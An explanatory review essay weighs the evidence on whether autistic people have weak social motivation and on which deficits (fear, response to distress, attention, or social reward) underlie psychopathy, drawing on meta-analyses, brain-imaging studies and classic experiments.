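Both theories predict that an autistic ten-year-old would have few friends and often misread people, but they make different predictions about simpler situations. Difficulty understanding people should mostly disappear when there is nothing to understand, such as when someone presses a key to see a smile, whereas low social motivation should still show. The original motivation theory also implies that autistic people find smiles less rewarding than other people do, but find money just as rewarding.

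Finally, if the theory is right, the loss of interest should come before the loss of skill. Unruh and Mosconi (2026), in *Reward processing differences in autism*, note that autistic toddlers as young as 12 months turn less toward faces and the sound of their own name than toddlers with other developmental delays do. That is early enough to fit the theory, though Jones and Klin's recordings suggest that looking at eyes is still normal at two months. *Development of the Stanford Social Dimensions Scale* points out that only studies following the same children over time could show which loss causes the other.

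### Do autistic people look at others less?

*Social orienting and social seeking behaviors in ASD* (Hedger, Dubey and Chakrabarti, 2020) pooled 167 results from 96 articles, covering 2,546 autistic and 2,649 non-autistic people. In every study, participants could attend to something social or something non-social, such as a film of people beside a film of moving shapes. Most studies tracked participants' gaze. Autistic people paid less attention to the social part, with an effect size of 0.50. This means that a randomly chosen non-autistic person would pay more attention to the social part than a randomly chosen autistic person 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

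The results varied widely between studies. An estimated 76 per cent of the variation (a statistic called I²) was beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. The less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. When Hedger and colleagues added estimates of 26 missing results, the effect size fell to 0.35.

The effect size depended most on what participants were watching. It was 0.76 when the people on the screen were interacting with each other, 0.45 when there was no interaction, and 0.29 when someone on the screen tried to engage the viewer. This doesn't fit the motivation theory well. Being addressed directly is presumably more rewarding than watching strangers talk, so it should have produced the larger gap. Hedger and colleagues suggest that following several people at once is mentally demanding,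 which fits impaired social cognition better, or that autistic people dislike scenes of groups because they have had bad experiences in groups. Autistic participants also looked at people less than non-autistic participants did even when everyone was told to attend to them, and a lack of interest should matter less in that case.

A more basic difficulty is that all of these studies measured a preference. Suppose a typical child values a film of dancers at 3 and a film of moving shapes at 2, and therefore watches the dancers. A child who values the dancers at only 1 will watch the shapes, but so will a child who values the dancers at 3 and the shapes at 5. Only the first of these two has a weak social drive, and researchers can't tell them apart by recording where they look.

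### Do they make less effort to see people?

Looking takes little effort, so whether people will work to see someone is a better test of motivation. In some experiments, participants earn a picture of a smiling face by pressing a key quickly or accurately. In others, they keep pressing to prolong a picture, or choose between a film of a person and a film of objects. *Measuring the value of social engagement in adults with and without autism* (Dubey, Ropar and Hamilton, 2015) tested 30 autistic adults and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ on a task called "choose a movie", which combined choice with effort.

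Hedger and colleagues found only 28 usable results of this kind, from 945 people. Overall, autistic people made less effort for social rewards, but the effect size was 0.24, about half as large as for looking. If you again picked one person at random from each group, the non-autistic person would make more effort 57 per cent of the time. I² was 64 per cent, so these studies disagreed considerably too. The results varied with the type of task:

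| What the task measured | Number of results | Effect size | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between social and non-social rewards | 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.94 |
| Key presses to see more | 4 | 0.29 | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 9 | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.38 |
| Speed | 8 | −0.04 | −0.32 to 0.23 |

Only the choice tasks showed a clear difference. The speed and accuracy tasks can detect motivation, because participants usually respond faster when a reward is on offer. But someone choosing between a person and an object may choose the object because they like objects more than most people do, like the child who prefers moving shapes.

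Intelligence may account for much of the rest. The effect size was 0.04, or almost zero, in studies that matched the two groups on non-verbal IQ, and 0.51 in studies that did not. Most of these tasks require people to remember instructions and respond quickly, so a group with a lower average IQ could look less motivated just because it was worse at the task. Hedger and colleagues treat this as tentative, because neither IQ matching nor the type of task had a detectable effect when they analysed several such factors together. However, an analysis of only 28 results could easily miss a true effect.

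### Is the difference specifically social?

Brain scans can avoid the problem of preferences, because researchers can measure the response to a face without offering an alternative. Clements, Zoltowski and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism*, combined 13 studies with 259 autistic participants and found unusual activity in the brain's reward circuits. However, as *Selective Mutism and Its Relations to Social Anxiety Disorder and Autism Spectrum* notes, the difference was no greater for social rewards than for non-social ones.

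The response to social rewards also changed during a trial. Unruh and Mosconi report that while autistic people waited for a social reward, their striatum, a deep brain structure central to reward, was less active than other people's. Once the face appeared, their striatum and amygdala were more active than other people's. If autistic people simply found faces less rewarding, their response should have been weaker at both points. They may anticipate social rewards less but react strongly when they come, though a strong reaction in these regions need not be pleasant.

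A later study at several sites also found that the striatum responded less in autistic people while they waited for a social reward. Unruh and Mosconi think the strongest support for the theory may be another experiment, in which people saw familiar faces and pictures of their own favourite objects. A frontal region involved in enjoying rewards responded less to the faces in autistic people than in others, but responded about equally to the objects in both groups. The theory predicts this specifically social difference, but a single experiment is weaker evidence than the pooled studies.

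Results from learning experiments are also mixed. *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* is one of several studies in which autistic people learned less well from social rewards than from money, but other studies have found difficulty learning from non-social feedback too.

Some researchers who favour the theory have responded by broadening it. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a version in which infants with early signs of autism are less motivated by both social and non-social things. This version fits the scans better, but it does not explain why many autistic people have intense interests in particular objects or topics.

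Benjamin Yerys, a child psychologist who worked on Clements's meta-analysis, suggests instead that autistic people find their interests unusually rewarding, and that these interests may, over time, crowd out ordinary rewards such as company. A child who started with a normal social drive could then lose years of social practice. The Transmitter's *reward system differences may underlie multiple autism features* describes a study Yerys led, in which autistic children had a much stronger reward response to films about a favourite topic than to films of social scenes. Other children responded similarly to both.

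If either explanation is right, autism is a poor natural experiment on social instincts, because autistic people differ in how they respond to rewards in general or in how appealing they find certain objects. Evidence for a weak social drive would have to show a difference that remains after researchers control for both IQ and the appeal of objects, and few studies have done so.

### Does weak motivation lead to poor skill?

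Researchers have done less to test the later part of the chain. Unruh and Mosconi cite a study in which autistic children's social motivation predicted their social skills even after allowing for their general cognitive abilities. The theory predicts this, but social skills could also affect motivation. In Unruh and Mosconi's model, poor working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds, makes it hard to keep up with a conversation. The conversation goes badly, and the person finds the next one less appealing. On this account, autistic people learn low motivation from experience.

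*Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* found that boys who took less pleasure in company flattered less. Flattery requires both caring about another person's opinion and guessing what would please them, so weak motivation, poor theory of mind or both could explain the result. The study therefore doesn't establish the causal claim in its title.

*Social attention in anorexia nervosa and autism spectrum disorder* found that autistic people looked at faces less than a comparison group did, but those with more difficulties in social motivation did not look at faces any less than those with fewer. If orienting is a sign of motivation, they should have looked less. The link may be missing because the questionnaire's motivation items also cover anxiety and inhibition, so someone who scores high for difficulties may want company but be afraid of it.

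Theory of mind, the rival explanation, has not done better. *Heterogeneity thwarts autism explanatory power* describes a meta-analysis in which theory of mind explained 4.5 per cent of the variation in social functioning, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes* reports a study that measured all three in autistic and non-autistic adults and found that they predicted little about how the adults' interactions would turn out. The other person, or how well the two people match, may matter more.

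### Behaviour that looks like disinterest

In 2019, the psychologists Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar argued that researchers were mistaking unusual behaviour for a lack of interest. They focused on four common behaviours in autistic people: making little eye contact, rarely pointing things out to others, repeating movements such as hand-flapping, and repeating other people's words. Each can have another explanation. For example, someone may look away from a speaker's face to concentrate on the words, or repeat a phrase because it is the easiest way to take a turn in the conversation.

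*Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* summarises three objections to the claim that autistic people lack social motivation. Many autistic people say that they want relationships. Their behaviour has explanations that do not assume weak motivation. And a person's social motivation is not fixed, because it depends on how others interpret and respond to their behaviour. For example, parents who take a child's averted gaze for indifference may talk to the child less, which gives the child less reason to seek them out.

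According to *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation*, most autistic adolescents and adults in many studies say they want friendships and relationships about as much as other people do. *Selective Mutism and Its Relations* notes that autistic children often report loneliness. This is especially good evidence of social motivation, because being lonely means wanting more company than one has.

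Defenders of the theory can accept most of this. They claim that autistic people have less social motivation on average, not that they have none, so many autistic people may still want friends. Wanting friends is also different from enjoying each encounter, just as a person may want to be fit but find every run a chore. The tests of looking and effort measure something closer to enjoyment, while questionnaires measure the wish for friends. Most of the testimony also comes from people who can describe their feelings in words, and their experience may differ from that of autistic people who cannot. Finally, showing that averted gaze could have a cause other than low social motivation does not show that it does.

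These replies defend the theory but also narrow it. If autistic people can want company as much as anyone else, whatever is weaker in autism is not the whole social drive, and the phrase "extreme case of diminished social motivation" is too strong. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* notes that several trials of oxytocin, a hormone tested as a way to make company more rewarding, found no benefit or a negative effect. These results are only weak evidence against the theory, because the hormone may not have made company more rewarding for the people who took it.

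### Is eye contact unrewarding or unpleasant?

Some autistic people say that eye contact is uncomfortable or even painful. Some researchers think this discomfort, rather than a lack of interest in eyes, explains why they avoid it. S.M. also tends not to look at people's eyes, but not because she dislikes them.

If autistic people find eye contact unpleasant, their amygdala and body should react strongly when they look at a face, and they should avoid contact more as it becomes more intense. If they find it unrewarding, the reaction should be weak. The strong amygdala response in the pooled brain scans fits discomfort better. Unruh and Mosconi suggest that this response may reflect poorer control over emotional reactions, which may lead some autistic people to avoid others. However, Barrett's account of the amygdala implies that its activity is not a measure of distress.

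Hedger and colleagues found that the gap in looking between autistic and non-autistic people was smallest when someone on the screen tried to engage the viewer. This seems to count against discomfort as the explanation for the gap, but it is weak evidence about whether autistic people avoid eyes, because the analysis combined looks at the eyes with looks at the mouth and the rest of the face. A person who avoided the eyes by watching the mouth would have scored the same as one who looked at the eyes.

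The discomfort may come from the noise, speed and unpredictability of conversation rather than from people as such. Photographs have none of these qualities. Unruh and Mosconi describe an experiment that instead used real touch from another person, with flavoured drinks as the non-social reward. Autistic participants' brains responded more strongly than other people's in regions that process sensation, but not in the reward circuits. An autistic person might therefore leave a party because of the noise and jostling, yet still miss the people. This also fits the infants later diagnosed with autism who looked less at an examiner when she tickled them but not when she sang.

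### A problem between people

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world very differently. He called this the "double empathy problem" and argued that researchers usually treat it as the autistic person's failure.

There is good evidence that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic people's expressions and thoughts, quickly formed bad impressions of them, and became reluctant to interact with them. This reluctance could also deprive an autistic child of social practice, much as the motivation theory describes, but the cause would be other people's lack of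 interest, not the child's.

Milton's account also predicts that two autistic people should communicate well, as should two non-autistic people, while mixed pairs should struggle because of the mismatch. Catherine Crompton and colleagues first tested this with a version of the game in which children whisper a message down a line. The first person heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on, and the researchers counted how many details survived. The 72 adults formed three groups of 24, which *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* describes as autistic, non-autistic and mixed.

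The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic chains, while the mixed chains lost details faster. People also reported better rapport, or feeling more at ease, with partners from their own group. The result became influential, but there were only three chains of eight people for each type. One forgetful person near the start of a chain could have affected everyone after them.

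For the 2025 study, Crompton and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They registered their predictions in advance, shortened the chains to six people, added a factual passage, and told only some participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. They planned 54 chains.

Autistic chains again did about as well as non-autistic ones, but this time so did the mixed chains. The researchers compared how well two explanations predicted the data, using a measure called a Bayes factor. The story data were about 8 times more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, and the factual passage data were 125 times more likely. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic chains, but nobody had predicted this, the effect was tiny, and it only just reached statistical significance.

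The ratings of rapport did not support the mismatch idea either. On a scale from 0 to 500, people passing on information in non-autistic chains gave ratings 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Among people receiving information, the gaps were 22 and 21 points, though the gap between non-autistic and autistic chains narrowly missed statistical significance. Ratings in autistic and mixed chains were therefore almost the same, although Crompton and colleagues write that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other. Knowing about the diagnosis raised receivers' ratings by about 20 points.

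The researchers suggest that differences in age, gender and ethnicity in their more varied sample hid an effect of mismatch. Some autistic participants may also have worked hard to appear non-autistic, which would have helped the mixed chains. Both are reasonable possibilities, but a well-designed study that found no breakdown between groups doesn't support a theory that predicts one. The fairest reading is that retelling a passage is too simple to reveal whatever goes wrong in a real conversation, or that the original result was partly due to chance.

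The 2025 study is still evidence against the view that autistic people communicate poorly with everyone. But it provides almost no evidence about motivation, because the researchers told everyone whom to talk to and what to talk about. The motivation theory is about what people do when they are free to do something else. All the participants spoke, and their average IQ was high, so the result may not apply to autistic people with little speech or an intellectual disability.

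### All autistic people, or some of them?

The same average difference can come from very different patterns. Imagine a measure of social interest on which non-autistic people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and autistic people average 45. Every autistic person might be 5 points less interested than they would otherwise have been. Or one in three might be 15 points less interested, while the others are typical. Both patterns give an average of 45, but the standard deviation of the autistic scores would stay at 10 in the first case and rise to about 12 in the second.

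The available figures do not settle which is closer to the truth. I² measures disagreement between studies, not between people, so a high value does not prove that there are subgroups. However, the effects in both of Hedger and colleagues' analyses were smaller when researchers had confirmed the diagnosis with the standard examination, the one Paul and colleagues gave to S.M. This suggests that people diagnosed with autism in different ways differ in social interest.

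Sex may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Studies of looking recruited about six times as many males as females, and Hedger and colleagues cite recent work in which the way autistic girls looked at people was more like that of non-autistic children. But in the studies of effort, samples with more females showed a larger gap between autistic and non-autistic people. Hedger and colleagues suggest that people tolerate shyness more readily in girls, so a girl may need to be unusually withdrawn before anyone refers her for a diagnosis. Crompton's autistic participants were mostly women and non-binary people, unlike those in most of the research on motivation.

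Autistic people do not generally lack social motivation. Most of the autistic adolescents and adults whom researchers have asked want relationships. The average gap in effort between autistic and non-autistic people is small, and it nearly vanishes when the groups have similar non-verbal IQs. Some autistic people probably do find company less rewarding than most people do, and for them the social motivation theory may correctly explain how their difficulties began. Others seem to want company but find it overwhelming or get rejected. Nobody has yet shown how many people are in each group, or whether infants' early responses predict which group they will join. To find out, researchers would have to measure interest in people, discomfort and the appeal of objects separately in the same infants, then follow them until they are old enough to say what they want.

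## What is missing in psychopathy?

Many autistic people want company but find socializing hard, whereas a person with psychopathy may charm people and read them well enough to deceive them, then hurt them without feeling bad about it. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Such a person may lack fear, a reaction to other people's distress, attention to anything beyond the immediate goal, or the ordinary pleasure of friendly contact. Only the reaction to distress and the pleasure in contact would be social instincts, so if the fault lies in fear or attention, someone can become callous without losing a social instinct.

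### What the checklist measures

Most of this research relies on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained interviewer scores each item 0, 1 or 2. Eight items make up Factor 1, which covers how a person treats and feels about others, including lying, manipulation, grandiosity and a lack of remorse or empathy. Ten make up Factor 2, which covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, poor control of temper and a history of varied crime. The other two items, about sexual and marital history, belong to neither factor.

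People who score 30, the usual North American cutoff, can therefore be very different. One man might score 16 on Factor 1, 10 on Factor 2 and 4 on the remaining items, while another might score 8, 18 and 4. The first has the highest possible score for coldness and manipulation, and the second is an impulsive repeat offender who is only moderately callous. If a study finds a brain difference between "psychopaths" and other people, the difference may be related to callousness, impulsiveness or both.

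The cutoff also varies. Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues note in *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (2025) that European offenders tend to score lower than North American ones, and that some researchers recommend a cutoff of 25 outside North America. Their own study included German men who scored 20 or more. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018), Shane and Groat put Americans who scored 20 or less in their "low psychopathy" group. A man who scored exactly 20 would therefore count as psychopathic in one study and as a comparison in the other. Marsh notes in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013) that psychopathic traits seem to vary continuously across the population, so any cutoff is a convention.

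### Why so much of the evidence comes from prisons

Perhaps one adult in a hundred would reach the cutoff. Among prisoners, *Psychopathy to Altruism* (Sonne and Gash, 2018) gives estimates of 16 per cent for men in the United States, and 8 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women in England and Wales. At these rates, a researcher would need to interview about 3,000 members of the public to find 30 people who reach the cutoff, but fewer than 200 American male prisoners.

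Studying psychopathy in offenders has other problems. In Shane and Groat's sample of people on probation or parole, a score based on years of regular drug use averaged 27 among those high in psychopathy and 15 among those low in it. Heavy drug use could affect the brain by itself. The checklist also gives points for crime, so a sample selected with it will contain many criminals whether or not crime is central to the condition. And prisons hold only people who were caught, so prison samples may miss callous people with enough self-control to stay out of prison.

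Studies of people outside prison can give a different answer. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* tested male college students and found that those high in psychopathic traits had a stronger response in the brain areas that process touch when they saw pictures of painful injuries. Students rarely have extreme scores, so this does not refute the prison studies, but it suggests that mild psychopathy is not simply a weaker form of what prison researchers see.

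### What the four explanations predict

The explanations overlap in what they say about a typical psychopathic offender, but they disagree about simple laboratory tests:

| If the core problem is | Reaction to a coming electric shock | Reaction to someone crying | Does directing the person's attention help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fear | Weak | Normal, unless the crying is frightening | No |
| No response to distress | Normal | Weak | No |
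| Narrow attention | Weak when busy with something else | Weak when busy with something else | Yes |
| Altered social reward | Normal | Weak, or even pleasant | No |

Real theories are less tidy than this. A person could also have more than one of these problems, and their results would then look like a mixture of the rows.

### Lykken's maze

The classic evidence for low fear in psychopathy is still an experiment David Lykken published in 1957. Participants learned a "mental maze" by choosing one of four levers at each of 20 steps. One lever was correct, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Nobody told the participants to avoid the shocks, but most people gradually shifted their mistakes to the harmless levers. The offenders who best matched the clinical description of psychopathy learned the correct route as well as anyone else, but were much worse at learning to avoid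 the shocks.

Lykken thought that punishment works through fear. A boy who hits his sister and gets into trouble feels a twinge of fear the next time he raises his hand, and the twinge stops him. A boy who feels little fear can learn the rule, but little holds him back when he wants to break it.

Later experiments mostly agreed with Lykken. According to Marsh's review, people with psychopathy frown less than other people, sweat less while they wait for something unpleasant, and startle less when they expect a threat. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the same result with pictures. Most prisoners startle more strongly while looking at images of assaults and mutilations, but prisoners high in psychopathy do not. Marsh also describes a study in which two adolescents with psychopathic traits said they had never felt fear, while none of the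 comparison adolescents said this.

The deficit seems fairly specific. People with psychopathy get angry at least as readily as others, feel disgust, and are excited by the prospect of a reward. One bank robber told the psychologist Robert Hare, who developed the psychopathy checklist, that he did not understand why tellers shook or vomited when he pointed a gun at them. When asked whether his own heart ever pounded, he said it did during sex and fights.

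The most serious problem for the low-fear account is S.M., who is almost fearless but does not prey on others. Her brain damage probably began at about age ten, though, so she may already have learned through fear not to harm others.

The maze result also depends on the punishment. In 1970, Frank Schmauk repeated the experiment with three kinds of punishment, and psychopathic offenders learned to avoid the wrong levers when pressing them lost them money. So they can learn from punishment when they care about it. In 2016, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues reviewed decades of research and concluded that psychopathy impairs the automatic detection of threats and the body's response to them, but they found little evidence that it weakens the conscious feeling of fear. Marsh's review reaches a different conclusion about conscious fear, citing the adolescents' own accounts.

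### From a victim's tears to a forbidden act

When one dog beats another in a fight, the loser may expose its throat, and the winner usually stops attacking. In the 1990s, James Blair drew on this observation to propose that humans have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Signs of distress, such as a sad face or crying, activate this mechanism, which interrupts whatever the observer is doing.

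When a three-year-old grabs a toy and the other child bursts into tears, the crying triggers the mechanism, which makes the first child stop and produces an unpleasant surge of arousal. This happens many times over the next few years, with toys, pushes and bites. Through ordinary conditioning, the child comes to associate the feeling with the act that caused the tears, so the feeling comes before anyone cries, and eventually at the mere thought of pushing someone. The child now has an aversion to causing harm that does not depend on punishment.

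Only the first step in this sequence is innate. The rest is learned, and the learning requires other people who cry when they are hurt. A child born without the mechanism would see others cry just as often, but the crying would only be information to them, and the aversion would never form.

There is direct evidence for a weak first step. In 1997, Blair and colleagues measured the sweating response of 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others to pictures of distressed people, threatening pictures and neutral ones. The psychopathic men responded less to the distressed people but normally to the threats (second row of the table), which is hard to explain by low fear. But in a similar test by Blair's group, antisocial adolescents with psychopathic tendencies responded less both to pictures of distress, such as a crying child, and to threats, such as an attacking dog.

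Tests of emotion recognition support the same conclusion. Marsh describes two meta-analyses that found that people with psychopathic or antisocial tendencies are worse than others at recognising fear in faces, but about as good at recognising anger. The deficit for sadness was smaller and less consistent. This fits poorly with Blair's account, since a sad face is a more obvious sign of distress than a frightened one. In the second meta-analysis, published in 2012, Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled 26 studies and concluded that the deficit extends to several emotions, including happiness. If so, a mechanism that responds only to distress cannot be the whole explanation.

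One brain-scanning result fits Blair's account even less well. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared offenders with psychopathic traits, autistic people and a control group while they saw and heard other people's expressions. The offenders' brains responded less than the control group's to almost everything, including laughter, but responded normally to crying. On Blair's account, crying should have produced the clearest difference.

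### Moral rules and school rules

Blair also predicted a difference in moral judgment. By about the age of four, most children distinguish between what the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel called conventional and moral rules. They say that talking in class, which breaks a conventional rule, would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting, which breaks a moral rule, would not.

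The violence inhibition mechanism could explain this. Hitting makes someone cry, so children develop an aversion to it that remains even if a teacher permits it. Talking in class doesn't make anyone cry, so it is wrong only because there is a rule against it. People without the mechanism would have only rules to go on, so they would be expected to treat hitting as a convention too, and to accept it if the authorities do.

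In 1995, Blair put these questions to ten psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals and ten other patients. As he had predicted, the psychopathic patients failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but they erred in the opposite direction, saying that everything was wrong, even talking in class with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to convince the staff that they had reformed. This is plausible, but the best-known evidence for the theory then depends on an explanation added after the result. The psychopathic patients also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when they explained their answers, which fits the theory better.

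In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 offenders a mixed list of acts and asked which were moral violations and which conventional. To remove the temptation to impress by calling everything immoral, they told the offenders in advance that half were of each kind. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but intelligence and some narrower groups of checklist items did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people don't know what is morally wrong.

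The test may also be less revealing than it seemed. In 2007, Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that many ordinary adults said harmful acts such as whipping a sailor could be acceptable if an authority allowed them or if they happened long ago. If people without psychopathy sometimes treat harm as a matter of convention, treating it that way is poor evidence of a missing instinct.

These failures weaken the claim about knowledge more than the claim about feeling. By living among other people, an adult can learn which acts society calls immoral without ever having felt an aversion to them, much as S.M. knew what sort of person most people distrust.

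### Not noticing

Joseph Newman thought psychopathic people can feel fear and distress, but don't feel them while they are busy with something else. Most people pursuing a goal automatically pause when something unexpected happens and consider what it means. Newman called this response modulation, and argued that psychopathic people pause much less. A robber concentrating on the till would barely notice the cashier's terror, just as someone absorbed in a phone call may walk past a friend without noticing.

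Newman's group showed this with a card game in 1987. Players won or lost money on each card. At first nearly every card won, but the odds worsened steadily until every card lost. Players could stop at any time. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing much longer than others and lost more. When the researchers made everyone wait five seconds after each result, with a record of their wins and losses on the screen, psychopathic prisoners stopped about as sensibly as the rest. If they simply had no fear of losing, the short pause should not have helped.

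In a 2010 experiment, Newman's group tested the same idea against Lykken's theory. They showed 125 prisoners a series of red and green letters and warned them that a shock might follow letters of one colour. When the task was to name the colour, the psychopathic men startled as strongly at the threatening letters as the others did. When the task concerned something else about the letters, so that the threat was a distraction, their startle response was weak. This is the most persuasive evidence for the attention account, because the same men's fear response depended on what they were attending to.

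Still, when Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld pooled 94 samples in 2015, the average correlation between psychopathy and this kind of attention problem was only about 0.2, and the true figure may be smaller if negative results went unpublished. The theory also leaves some behavior unexplained. Someone who ignores everything but the current goal would often be careless and might hurt others without noticing, but this does not explain why the goal is so often to exploit somebody, or why a person who has had plenty of time to reflect on a victim's suffering would feel no remorse.

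Evidence from children also suggests that attention is not the whole problem. In 2012, Essi Viding and colleagues showed boys frightened faces too briefly for the boys to notice them consciously. Among boys with serious behaviour problems, the amygdala responded less in those with high callous-unemotional traits than in those with low ones. Deliberate concentration on something else seems unlikely to explain a weaker response to faces the boys did not know they had seen.

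### Enjoying the wrong things

The remaining explanation concerns what psychopathic people want from others. Most people enjoy being kind, being liked and spending time with friends. Someone who got little from these things but enjoyed having power over people would have reason to seek people out and mistreat them.

In 2014, Lucy Foulkes, Viding and colleagues gave questionnaires to 505 adults. Those with more psychopathic traits said they got less enjoyment from friendly interactions and more from treating others callously. The researchers called this "inverted" social reward. In a second study, of 110 people, those who scored high on manipulative traits responded relatively faster when they could earn social approval than when they could earn money. So such people are not indifferent to others, and they may value admiration a lot.

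The questionnaire result is weaker than it looks, because questionnaires on psychopathy already ask whether a person is callous. Someone who agrees with a statement about callousness on one questionnaire will probably agree with a similar one on another. The participants were also members of the public, few of whom would reach the checklist's cutoff for psychopathy.

Psychopathic people may respond unusually strongly to rewards of every kind, not just social ones. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, cite studies that link psychopathy to a larger striatum and to more activity there while people await a reward. PsyPost's *Brain network of psychopathic criminal functions differently* (2016) describes an experiment that compared convicted offenders with people who had several psychopathic traits but no convictions. The researchers concluded that crime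 results from a strong focus on reward combined with poor self-control, an explanation that doesn't require a separate appetite for cruelty.

Cruelty also needs a separate explanation from callousness. Losing Blair's mechanism would remove the brake on hurting others when it was useful, but it wouldn't make hurting them more enjoyable. Marsh notes that psychopathic traits are particularly good at predicting violence that serves a purpose, such as assault during a robbery. Most psychopathic harm may therefore require only the loss of this brake, while a smaller number of people who hurt others for its own sake may also find others' distress rewarding instead of unpleasant.

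### Told to empathise

All four explanations relied mostly on experiments in which participants only looked at things. In 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues in Groningen asked what happens when psychopathic offenders try to feel something for another person. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* reproduces the press release, which explains the procedure.

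The researchers scanned 18 psychopathic offenders from a secure institution and 26 other men. Everyone first watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, with instructions to watch as they would any film. They then watched the films again, with instructions to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched each participant's own hand in the same ways, to find out which brain regions responded when he was touched or hurt himself.

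When most people see someone else in pain, some of the brain regions that process their own pain become active, which scientists call a vicarious response. The offenders' vicarious responses were weaker than the other men's during the first viewing, but the difference nearly disappeared during the second. According to The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers told the BBC that psychopathic people have "a switch to turn it on and off" and that the switch seems to be off by default.

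Shane and Groat found something similar for emotions that are not about another person. They showed 67 offenders unpleasant pictures for six seconds each, and told them before each one to watch naturally, to increase their emotional response or to decrease it. When watching naturally, the 15 men and women with the highest checklist scores had weaker responses than the rest in most of the brain regions involved in emotion. When they tried to increase their response, activity rose in the same regions as in everyone else. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes the same pattern in a study by Lindsey Drayton and colleagues, where psychopathic offenders could work out what another person could see or think when asked, but did not do so automatically.

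This resembles S.M.'s trouble with frightened faces. She did not look at people's eyes unprompted, but recognised fear normally when the researchers told her to look. In both cases the later stages of a reaction seem to work, but whatever normally triggers them fails. However, S.M.'s researchers measured whether she answered correctly, while Meffert's team measured only brain activity. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* notes that this makes any conclusion about empathy speculative. An offender could activate the regions for touch and pain by remembering his own injuries, without caring about the man in the film.

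Experiments by Jean Decety and colleagues support that possibility. Neuroscience News' *A Neurological Basis for the Lack of Empathy in Psychopaths* covers a 2013 study in which 121 prisoners looked at pictures of injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined the accident happening either to themselves or to someone else. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025) explains that prisoners high in psychopathy responded strongly in regions linked to empathy when they imagined themselves in pain. When they imagined someone else in pain, these regions responded less than in prisoners low in psychopathy, while the ventral striatum, a part of the reward system, responded more. This may not mean that they felt pleasure, as some people concluded, because activity in one region is a poor guide to what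 someone feels, and the striatum also responds to things that are merely important or surprising.

Both teams told their participants to think about another person's pain, but only Meffert's offenders came close to normal. The instructions may explain this. A person told to feel what an actor feels can imagine himself in the actor's place, which Decety's prisoners could do. But if he is told that the pain belongs to someone else, he has to respond to it as another person's pain. If this explains the results, psychopathic people can still simulate pain but lack the tendency to be moved by it in others. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same people both sets of instructions.

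Steven Gillespie, Joseph McCleery and Lindsay Oberman questioned Meffert's conclusion in a letter to the journal that published the study, comparing psychopathy with autism. According to the University of Birmingham, they thought that autistic people's vicarious responses depend on how well they know the other person, while psychopathic people may have "a complete failure of empathy". The original team's response, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), *Reply*, addresses a different part of the letter, which described evidence that autistic people's vicarious responses are also weak without instructions and relatively normal with them. If so, weak responses without instructions cannot alone explain psychopathic behaviour, because autistic people do not generally exploit others.

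In Blair's account, children learn an aversion to hurting people because another's crying automatically makes them feel bad. Someone who could feel this only at will would not learn that aversion, and could use the ability to work out what a victim wants to hear. So lacking the automatic response in infancy could cause most of the same problems as being unable to feel it at all. The distinction matters more for treatment, since it may be easier to make an existing response habitual than to create one.

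The experiments support a weak automatic reaction to other people's suffering better than they support the alternatives, but the normal response to crying shows that this support is incomplete. Weak fear and narrow attention are probably real in some people with high scores, particularly on both factors. Blair now takes a broader view. *A cognitive neuroscience approach to understanding aggression and its treatment* (Blair, Habel and colleagues, 2025) describes several separate problems that can make people aggressive, including an overactive response to threat, poor control of emotion and faulty decisions about when to attack.

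### Do the brain findings hold up?

Studies of psychopathy don't consistently find abnormal activity in the same brain regions. They would have to if psychopathic prisoners lacked the basic "hardwiring" for caring about people, as a University of Chicago news release, *Psychopaths are not neurally equipped to have concern for others*, claimed.

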